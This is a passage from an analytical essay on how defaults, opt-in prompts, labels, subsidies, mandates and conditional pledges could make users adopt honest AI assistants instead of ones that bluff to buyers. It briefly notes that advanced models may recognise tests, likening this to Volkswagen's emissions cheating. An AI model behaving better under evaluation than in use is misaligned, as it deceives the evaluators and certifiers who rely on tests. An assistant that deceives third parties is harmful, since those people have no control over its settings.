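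Businesses also want protection mainly for themselves. A bank has good reason to demand that its supplier keep conversations private and that its chatbot never promise a refund by mistake, but less reason to demand that the chatbot tell customers about a cheaper account, as long as staying silent is legal. The Pentagon, one of the largest organisations ever to buy AI, used its bargaining power to demand fewer limits.

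### When the other side knows

Honesty can also pay directly if other people can recognise it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Ao and Wu use, two honest traders get 3 each, two bluffers get 1 each, and an honest trader who meets a bluffer gets 0. Suppose that everyone can see which assistant a trader uses, and that nobody deals honestly with a known bluffer. A bluffer then always gets 1. If a share $q$ of traders respond to an honest assistant with honesty and the rest take advantage of it, its user gets $3q$ on average. Honesty is the better choice, even for a selfish trader, when

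$$3q > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Such recognition could change the outcome in the example of the 100 sellers. The 70 who chose the bluffing assistant valued honesty at 50 cents but would have lost $2 by choosing the honest one, a net loss of $1.50. If buyers who trust a seller close deals faster or haggle less, and that is worth more than $1.50 a month to the seller, all 100 sellers will choose the honest assistant, and the $210 of harm will disappear without anyone's values changing.

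Traders who exploit a known cooperator still earn 4 instead of 3, so being recognised as a cooperator helps only where enough people return honesty or want to deal with the same seller again. This should help most between businesses that trade every month, and least when someone is selling a single wardrobe to a stranger. An honest assistant can refuse to lie about a rival offer and still turn down a low price, which leaves less for the other side to exploit.

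The harder condition is that buyers must be able to tell whether an assistant is honest. A bluffing assistant can also claim to be honest, and if buyers can't check, they will discount the claim from everyone. AI settings are easy to vary, which helps the honest version survive but makes this problem worse. A buyer who knows that Dana could have switched the honesty off a minute ago learns very little from the name of her assistant.

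## Interventions that have narrowed the gap

Buyers could use a certificate they trusted to find out whether Dana's assistant can bluff. Governments and companies have used certificates and several blunter measures to increase sales of ethical products that people praised but rarely bought. If they did the same for AI, the fifth premise of the argument from approval to adoption, that nothing intervenes, would be false.

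Each measure removes a different obstacle, so its success with eggs or electricity is a useful guide to AI only if the same obstacle keeps customers from buying ethical AI.

| Obstacle | Measure that removes it | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Habit and effort | A default | Constraints that are on from the start |
| Nobody asks the customer | A prompt that requires an answer | A question during set-up |
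| Missing or unbelievable information | A label or rating | Independent certification |
| The ethical product costs more | A subsidy or tax | A discount for constrained AI, or a tax on its rivals |
| One buyer among many | A mandate, or a promise that binds only if others join | Legal floors, procurement rules, agreements among companies |

### Green electricity by default

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Electricity is a good product for testing defaults because green power works exactly as well as any other kind, so customers who get it give up only money.

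*Automatically Green* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2013) describes two German cases that Daniel Pichert and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos published in 2008. In most of the country, fewer than 1% of customers used green electricity, although many said they would. In two places where it was the default, more than 90% used it. One was Schönau, a conservative town of about 2,500 people, where almost nobody opted out. The other was the area served by the supplier Energiedienst, which moved its customers to a green tariff in 1999 and offered a less green one that was 8% cheaper. About 94% stayed on the default, and 4.3% took the cheaper tariff.

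Neither case is a clean test. Schönau's residents had voted for the green supply in a referendum, and many of them owned a share of the company. Energiedienst's green tariff was 8% cheaper than the one it replaced, so customers who did nothing still saved money.

Stanford University's *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices* describes a randomised trial that Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz ran with nearly 42,000 German households. Green electricity cost about $21 a year extra. About 7% of households bought it when they had to select it themselves, while about 70% kept it when the supplier had preselected it. Lotz warned against reading too much into the result, because green energy was "extremely cheap in our case".

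The effect can last for years. Two Swiss suppliers, which together served about 234,000 households and 9,000 businesses, made a slightly more expensive renewable tariff the default. University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* reports that the share of households on conventional power fell from 97% to 15% at one supplier and from 98.8% to 11% at the other. At the first supplier, 80% of households and 71% of small and medium-sized businesses were still on the green tariff in the sixth year. The switch to clean power did not lead customers to use more electricity.

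*The Power of Green Defaults* (Kaiser, Bernauer and colleagues, 2020) compared regions of Germany and reported a much smaller effect. It estimated that a household was 19 percentage points more likely to have green electricity if every basic supplier in its region made it the default than if none did. This could partly reflect greener regions choosing greener suppliers. But the estimate is closer to the trial's result than it looks, because only about 28% of German households are on the basic tariff, and a default doesn't affect those who have already chosen something else. If a default moves 63 out of every 100 households on the basic tariff, as in the trial, the total effect is about 18 points.

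Germany's old default did not reflect what most customers wanted. When researchers asked people about five mixes of energy sources in 2009, they ranked their current mix fourth. In some experiments, requiring people to choose led at least as many to pick green electricity as a green default did. In an American online survey that Kaiser and colleagues cite, 82% picked green electricity when they had to choose, 76% kept it as a default, and 69% picked it when ordinary electricity was the default. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many German customers wanted green power and that the old default kept them from choosing it.

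Defaults are less effective when people notice what they are giving up. Sunstein and Reisch describe an experiment with office thermostats at the OECD, an international economic organisation. Lowering the default by 1°C led staff to choose lower temperatures, but lowering it by 2°C had a smaller effect because enough people felt cold and turned the heating back up.

When the only cost is money, a default can keep working until the amount is large. In a field study of carbon offsets for more than 30,000 flights, the slider on the booking platform was preset to an offset amount that customers could change. Springer Nature Communities' *How much can we nudge?* reports that 43% accepted it. The default still had some effect when the offset cost hundreds of euros, and lost it only near €800. These customers paid once, though, whereas Dana would see the cost of honesty again with every lost sale.

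Defaults can also have unwanted effects. Kaiser and colleagues cite evidence that defaults can leave poorer households paying more for electricity than they are willing to. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* examined countries that began to treat people as organ donors unless they objected. Donations after death rose by 7%, which could be due to chance, while donations by living people fell by 29%, partly because people thought there were now enough organs. In an experiment with a shared resource, *From self-interest to collective action* found that a selfish default led people to take more and a pro-social default led them to take less, but the selfish default's effect lasted longer. Both effects disappeared once the defaults were removed.

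An AI company could ship its assistant with honesty switched on and let users switch it off. The electricity results suggest that most users would leave it on if it cost them $21 a year. Dana's $7 a month comes to $84 a year, which would give her a reason to switch it off. Explaining the default might help a little. *Beyond Standard Defaults* found that giving reasons alongside a default led more people to choose green products, because they resented the default less. But if the explanation also covers the reasons for bluffing, a furniture seller may find those persuasive too.

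### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Users tap either "Allow Tracking" or "Ask App Not to Track", and both are free. Before that, apps could track any adult who had not found and changed a setting.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the result using data on billions of advertising slots. In the United States, the share of slots on Apple devices where advertisers could track the user fell from 73% to 18%. The fall ranged from 24 to 59 percentage points across 19 countries.

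The American figures are products of several smaller shares. Before the change, the calculation was roughly

$$0.93 \times 0.79 \approx 0.73,$$

where 0.93 is the share of use by adults and 0.79 the share of that use by people who had not blocked tracking on the whole device. By the end of March 2022, it was

$$0.93 \times 0.54 \times 0.93 \times 0.36 \approx 0.17.$$

Device-wide blocking had become more common, so the second factor, the share of use without such blocking, fell to 0.54. Apps asked for permission in 93% of the remaining cases, and users agreed in 36% of those. Counting both device-wide blocking and refusals of individual apps, people who had said no accounted for nearly four fifths of adult use, the same proportion that had appeared to say yes under the old rule.

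Estimates of the opt-in rate vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Early figures ran from 4% to 37%. According to Bauer's *ATT Opt-In Rates*, the lowest counted a person's status in every app they used, including some that had never shown the prompt, while the highest counted only answers to the prompt. Rates have also risen over time. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* cites data from the analytics company Adjust showing a rate of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022. Adjust reports 35% for the second quarter of 2025, while its competitor AppsFlyer (2025) reports 50%. On another page, AppsFlyer gives 40%, or 30% if people who never see the prompt are included. Both companies work for advertisers and have data from only some apps. Even their highest figure is far below the 79% who seemed to consent when they were not asked.

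App publishers bore most of the cost of this protection. Advertisers paid 51% more for users they could track, and from this Kraft and colleagues calculated that revenue from Apple users fell by about 21%. But the app market survived. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of new apps dropped sharply but recovered within weeks. Developers shifted slightly from advertising towards payments.

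The prompt did not stop all tracking. Kollnig and colleagues (2022) found in *Goodbye Tracking?* that 24.7% of the apps they examined could ask for permission, while 50.8% still contained the code for reading Apple's advertising identifier. Apple withholds the identifier from apps without permission, but many apps could still collect enough technical details to recognise a phone.

A similar prompt could work well for AI privacy, since most of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. It would work less well for honesty, because it would protect other people only as far as the user wanted to protect them. If the assistant asked "May I tell buyers things that aren't true?", Dana could say yes and lose nothing. But she would at least know what it was doing, and in the experiments on avoiding awkward facts, people were more generous when they could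 see the consequences.

### Labels that measure the right thing

Car buyers cannot judge a car's crash safety by looking at it. In 1997, the testing programme Euro NCAP began publishing star ratings for new cars in Europe. The Rover 100, an ageing small car, got one star for protecting its occupants. Its sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it. Other manufacturers redesigned their cars to score better.

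Euro NCAP also rated how badly each car would injure a pedestrian, but manufacturers improved pedestrian protection much more slowly than occupant protection. For years, many cars with four or five stars for occupants had only one or two for pedestrians. In 2009, Euro NCAP combined the scores into one overall rating, so a car had to protect pedestrians as well as its occupants to earn five stars. An AI certificate could similarly give each assistant a single grade that covers both privacy, which customers want for themselves, and honesty towards other people.

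Energy labels also combine the two interests, because an efficient fridge lowers its owner's bills as well as pollution. According to the European Commission, about two thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A, and by 2017 over 90% were rated A+ or better. The label was not the only cause, since the European Union (EU) was also banning the least efficient models. By 2017 the label hardly distinguished one product from another, and in 2021 the EU introduced a stricter scale.

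*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested how information about privacy affects the use of AI. Its 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35, with 50 coins to the dollar. Personalisation required sharing data, and a leak would cost the participant 30 coins, because a pricing algorithm would use the data to charge more. In a comparison group, the same loss came from a lottery unrelated to privacy.

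When participants knew that the chance of a loss was exactly 30%, about half of each group chose the AI. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the lottery group chose the AI, compared with 42% of those whose answers about their preferences might leak and 34% of those whose age, gender and income might leak. Vague privacy warnings seem to put people off more than a definite risk does, so a company with a good privacy record might gain customers by publishing its exact risk of a leak.

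Participants could then bid real money for a label guaranteeing that a second AI system would not leak their data. Those who had chosen the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. The standard basket was worth only 15 coins less than the personalised one, so nobody had a financial reason to bid more than 15. Erlei and colleagues conclude that demand for transparency is strong.

The bids are weaker evidence of concern about privacy than they appear. Participants could bid from 0 to 30 coins, so random bids would also have averaged 15. The lottery group bid about the same to avoid an ordinary surcharge, so participants may have been paying about 30 cents for certainty and nothing extra for privacy. People whose data had just leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while people who had lost the lottery did not, which is better evidence that participants cared about privacy.

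The label in this experiment was also always accurate, whereas Erlei and colleagues note that Apple's real privacy labels often disagree with what apps do. Software makes it easier to cheat on tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Advanced AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested too, so a certificate based on one published test could be very weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

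Certification also requires conduct that testers can measure. Naveed and Fain could count how often an assistant gave in to a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Testers can check almost as easily whether an assistant invents a rival offer. It is harder to measure whether an assistant fairly weighs the interests of someone outside the conversation, or whether a company will keep its promises about future models.

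### Making the ethical product no dearer

The more private of two DVD shops lost nearly all its customers when it charged €1 more than the other. A tax or subsidy can remove such a difference. Norway exempted electric cars from the heavy taxes it put on other cars, and in 2024 they made up almost nine in ten new cars sold there. Electric cars also improved greatly over those years, and their drivers had other privileges, so price does not explain all of the growth in sales.

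Small payments often do less than economists would expect. Sunstein and Reisch cite a study in Washington, D.C., in which a five-cent tax on disposable bags greatly reduced their use, while a five-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had almost no effect. They also report that making double-sided printing the default cut paper use at a Swedish university by 15%, whereas a 10% tax on paper would have cut it by about 2%.

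Many people ignore financial rewards. Gerster, Frondel and colleagues (2025), in *Premium Programs for Energy Conservation*, offered almost 4,500 people a bonus for reaching an energy-saving target. Only 11% of households signed up because of the bonus, and 42% never took part. Other rewards go to people who would have made the same choice without them. *Buy solar, get cashback* found that cashback led more people to choose subsidised renewable electricity only where it was not already the preferred option.

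In the earlier example of 100 sellers, a subsidy of slightly more than $1.50 a month would lead 70 of them to prefer the honest assistant. Paying it on every honest subscription would cost about $150 a month, including $45 for the 30 sellers who would have chosen the honest assistant anyway, and would prevent $210 of harm. A tax of the same size on the bluffing assistant would have the same effect without costing the government anything. Either scheme requires someone to decide which assistants count as honest, so it depends on the same tests as a label.

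### Eggs and bull bars

Unlike prices and labels, a law can stop customers from buying the other product. Since 2022, California has required all eggs sold in shells to come from cage-free hens. Before the rule, about 14% of the eggs Californians bought were cage-free. Nationally, specialty eggs of all kinds had 3.8% of the market in early 2010. By 2024, about 40% of American laying hens were cage-free, according to the US Department of Agriculture. The two national figures measure different things, but the change is clearly large.

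Part of the shift to cage-free eggs came from companies. From about 2015, hundreds of American restaurant chains, food manufacturers and supermarkets promised to buy only cage-free eggs, many of them by 2025. McDonald's finished its switch in the United States in early 2024. The supermarket chain Kroger instead lowered its target from 100% to about 70% and postponed it to 2030. A restaurant can include the extra few cents per egg in the price of a breakfast, and customers never see the cheaper option. Supermarkets display both kinds of egg side by side, so the gap between approval and purchases is most visible there and pledges are least reliable.

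A mandate can satisfy people who wouldn't buy the ethical product on their own, because everyone else then pays the extra dollar too. Dana could welcome a mandate even if she were purely selfish, since she does better when the people she bargains with can't bluff either.

Opt-out is the danger. People will keep using a regulated product only if

$$v - p - g \ge u,$$

where $v$ is what the unconstrained product was worth to them, $p$ is the price, $g$ is what the constraint takes away, and $u$ is the net value of their best alternative. A bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a car, adds little to $v$ for most drivers. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that many regulators banned bull bars because they were disproportionately dangerous to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Drivers gave up an accessory and kept the car. A self-driving car that might sacrifice its passenger has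 a much larger $g$, at least in the buyer's imagination, and an ordinary car is a good alternative. That would help to explain why interest in buying fell so far when a survey mentioned such a rule.

Cage-free laws have a moderate $g$ and leave shoppers who want eggs with few alternatives. But tolerance for higher prices is limited, and when bird flu pushed up egg prices in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days.

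### Promises that bind only if others join

People can sometimes act collectively without a government by making *conditional commitments*, in which each person promises to act only if enough others make the same promise. Crowdfunding websites such as Kickstarter use this rule and charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose a pledge to buy an ethical product takes effect once $k$ people have signed. As before, $\Delta$ is the extra price and $w$ is the value that each signer puts on the good done by one purchase. If fewer than $k-1$ others sign, signing costs nothing. If exactly $k-1$ others sign, one more signature brings the whole pledge into force and is worth $kw-\Delta$. If $k$ or more others sign, the pledge would have gone ahead anyway, and the extra signer loses $\Delta-w$. A person should therefore sign if

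$$p_1(kw-\Delta) \ge p_2(\Delta-w),$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that exactly $k-1$ others sign and $p_2$ the chance that at least $k$ do. With $\Delta$ at $1, $w$ at five cents and $k$ at 50, signing could gain $1.50 or lose 95 cents. It is worthwhile only if $p_1$ is at least 63% of $p_2$.

Among millions of customers, one signature is almost never decisive, so customers again have an incentive to free-ride. Requiring everyone to sign would solve that problem, because $p_2$ would be zero, but a single refusal would then void the pledge. Conditional commitments therefore suit small groups, such as the few companies that build the most advanced AI. Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, which it has since dropped, could have lost it customers while its competitors carried on. A promise to pause if all the leading companies did would not have that weakness, though somebody would have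 to check that each company kept it.

Competition law can block agreements between companies to raise ethical standards. In 2013, Dutch supermarkets, farmers and meat companies agreed to sell only chicken that met a higher welfare standard. The Dutch competition authority objected, estimating that the standard would add €1.46 to the cost of a kilogram and that consumers valued the benefits at only 82 cents. That calculation left out what people might want as citizens rather than as shoppers. In 2020, the authority reported that supermarkets had since exceeded the standard without an agreement, so collective action was less necessary in this case than its supporters had thought. AI companies that wanted to agree on ethical limits could face the same objection unless a law required or permitted the agreement.

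### An ethical knob or a mandatory setting?

Self-driving cars have produced the clearest debate about whether users should choose the ethics of their own machines. *The Ethical Knob* (Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical dial that the passenger can turn from egoist, which favours the people in the car, through impartial to altruist, which favours those outside it. The manufacturer would have to build a car that carries out the passenger's choice, and the passenger would be morally responsible for it. The law in many countries is also more lenient towards a person who harms somebody to save their own life than it might be towards a company that planned the death in advance.

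In *Autonomous Cars* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the law should impose a single ethics setting on everyone. They expect a Prisoner's Dilemma if people choose their own. For example, suppose the egoist setting reduces a passenger's yearly risk of death by one in a million but adds three in a million to the risks of other people on the road. Each passenger gains by choosing it, but if everyone does, each passenger's risk falls by one in a million and rises by an average of three in a million, so the roads are more dangerous for all. People who would happily accept an impartial rule may still choose the egoist setting because they don't want others to take advantage of them.

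Gogoll and Müller have the better argument when the harm falls on other people who also use the machine. But their approach works only if those people keep using it, and a car can't protect pedestrians if nobody buys it. The knob avoids that risk, but it also makes the choice very easy to change. That is a disadvantage if people behave well on most days and give in to temptation on others, as they did in the ten-round experiments.

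The two proposals can be combined by letting users adjust only some of an assistant's behaviour. AI companies already let customers change some behaviour while keeping other rules fixed. A reasonable limit is the point where a setting would harm someone other than the user. Users could choose an assistant that flatters them, with honest criticism as the default. They should not be able to change whether it may deceive a buyer, because the buyer has no control over the setting.

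### A legal floor for AI

The EU set such a limit in 2026. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Every product must meet this minimum, however much customers would pay for one that doesn't.

This case doesn't fit Gogoll and Müller's argument, because most of the victims aren't customers. Users of these apps would gain nothing from a rule that bound them all, so the ban had to come from voters and politicians. The prohibited function is also narrow, and few people who use AI for anything else will miss it. Broader rules have moved more slowly. The amendment that added the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

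The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. It will be hardest to enforce against *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run and modify them. Once a model is on thousands of private computers, nobody can recall it the way an app store can remove an app. Users can also get around defaults and prompts by changing the model's settings or retraining it.

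Open-weight models matter even to customers who would not choose one today. Suppose an assistant that bluffs is worth $30 a month to Dana and costs $20, so she gains $10. A free open-weight model that also bluffs is worth only $8 to her, so she ignores it. If the law then makes the paid assistant honest and she loses $5 in sales, her gain falls to $5 and she switches to the free model. Her buyers hear the same lies as before, but now from software the regulator cannot reach. Car owners who disliked the ban on bull bars had no such free substitute.

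The remedy is to regulate what people do as well as what companies sell. If lying to buyers carried an expected penalty of more than $3 a month, whatever software wrote the message, Dana would be better off keeping the honest assistant. This would require enforcing the rule against small sellers, which is expensive, but it would work even if the best open-weight models caught up with the paid ones.

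Large buyers can set minimum standards for what they buy without waiting for a law. A government can refuse to buy a chatbot that misleads the public, much as McDonald's refused eggs from caged hens. But the government's standard may not reach other customers. A farmer who has rebuilt a barn for one large customer can sell cage-free eggs to everyone else too, whereas an AI company can supply a strict version of its model to the government and a looser one to consumers at the same time.
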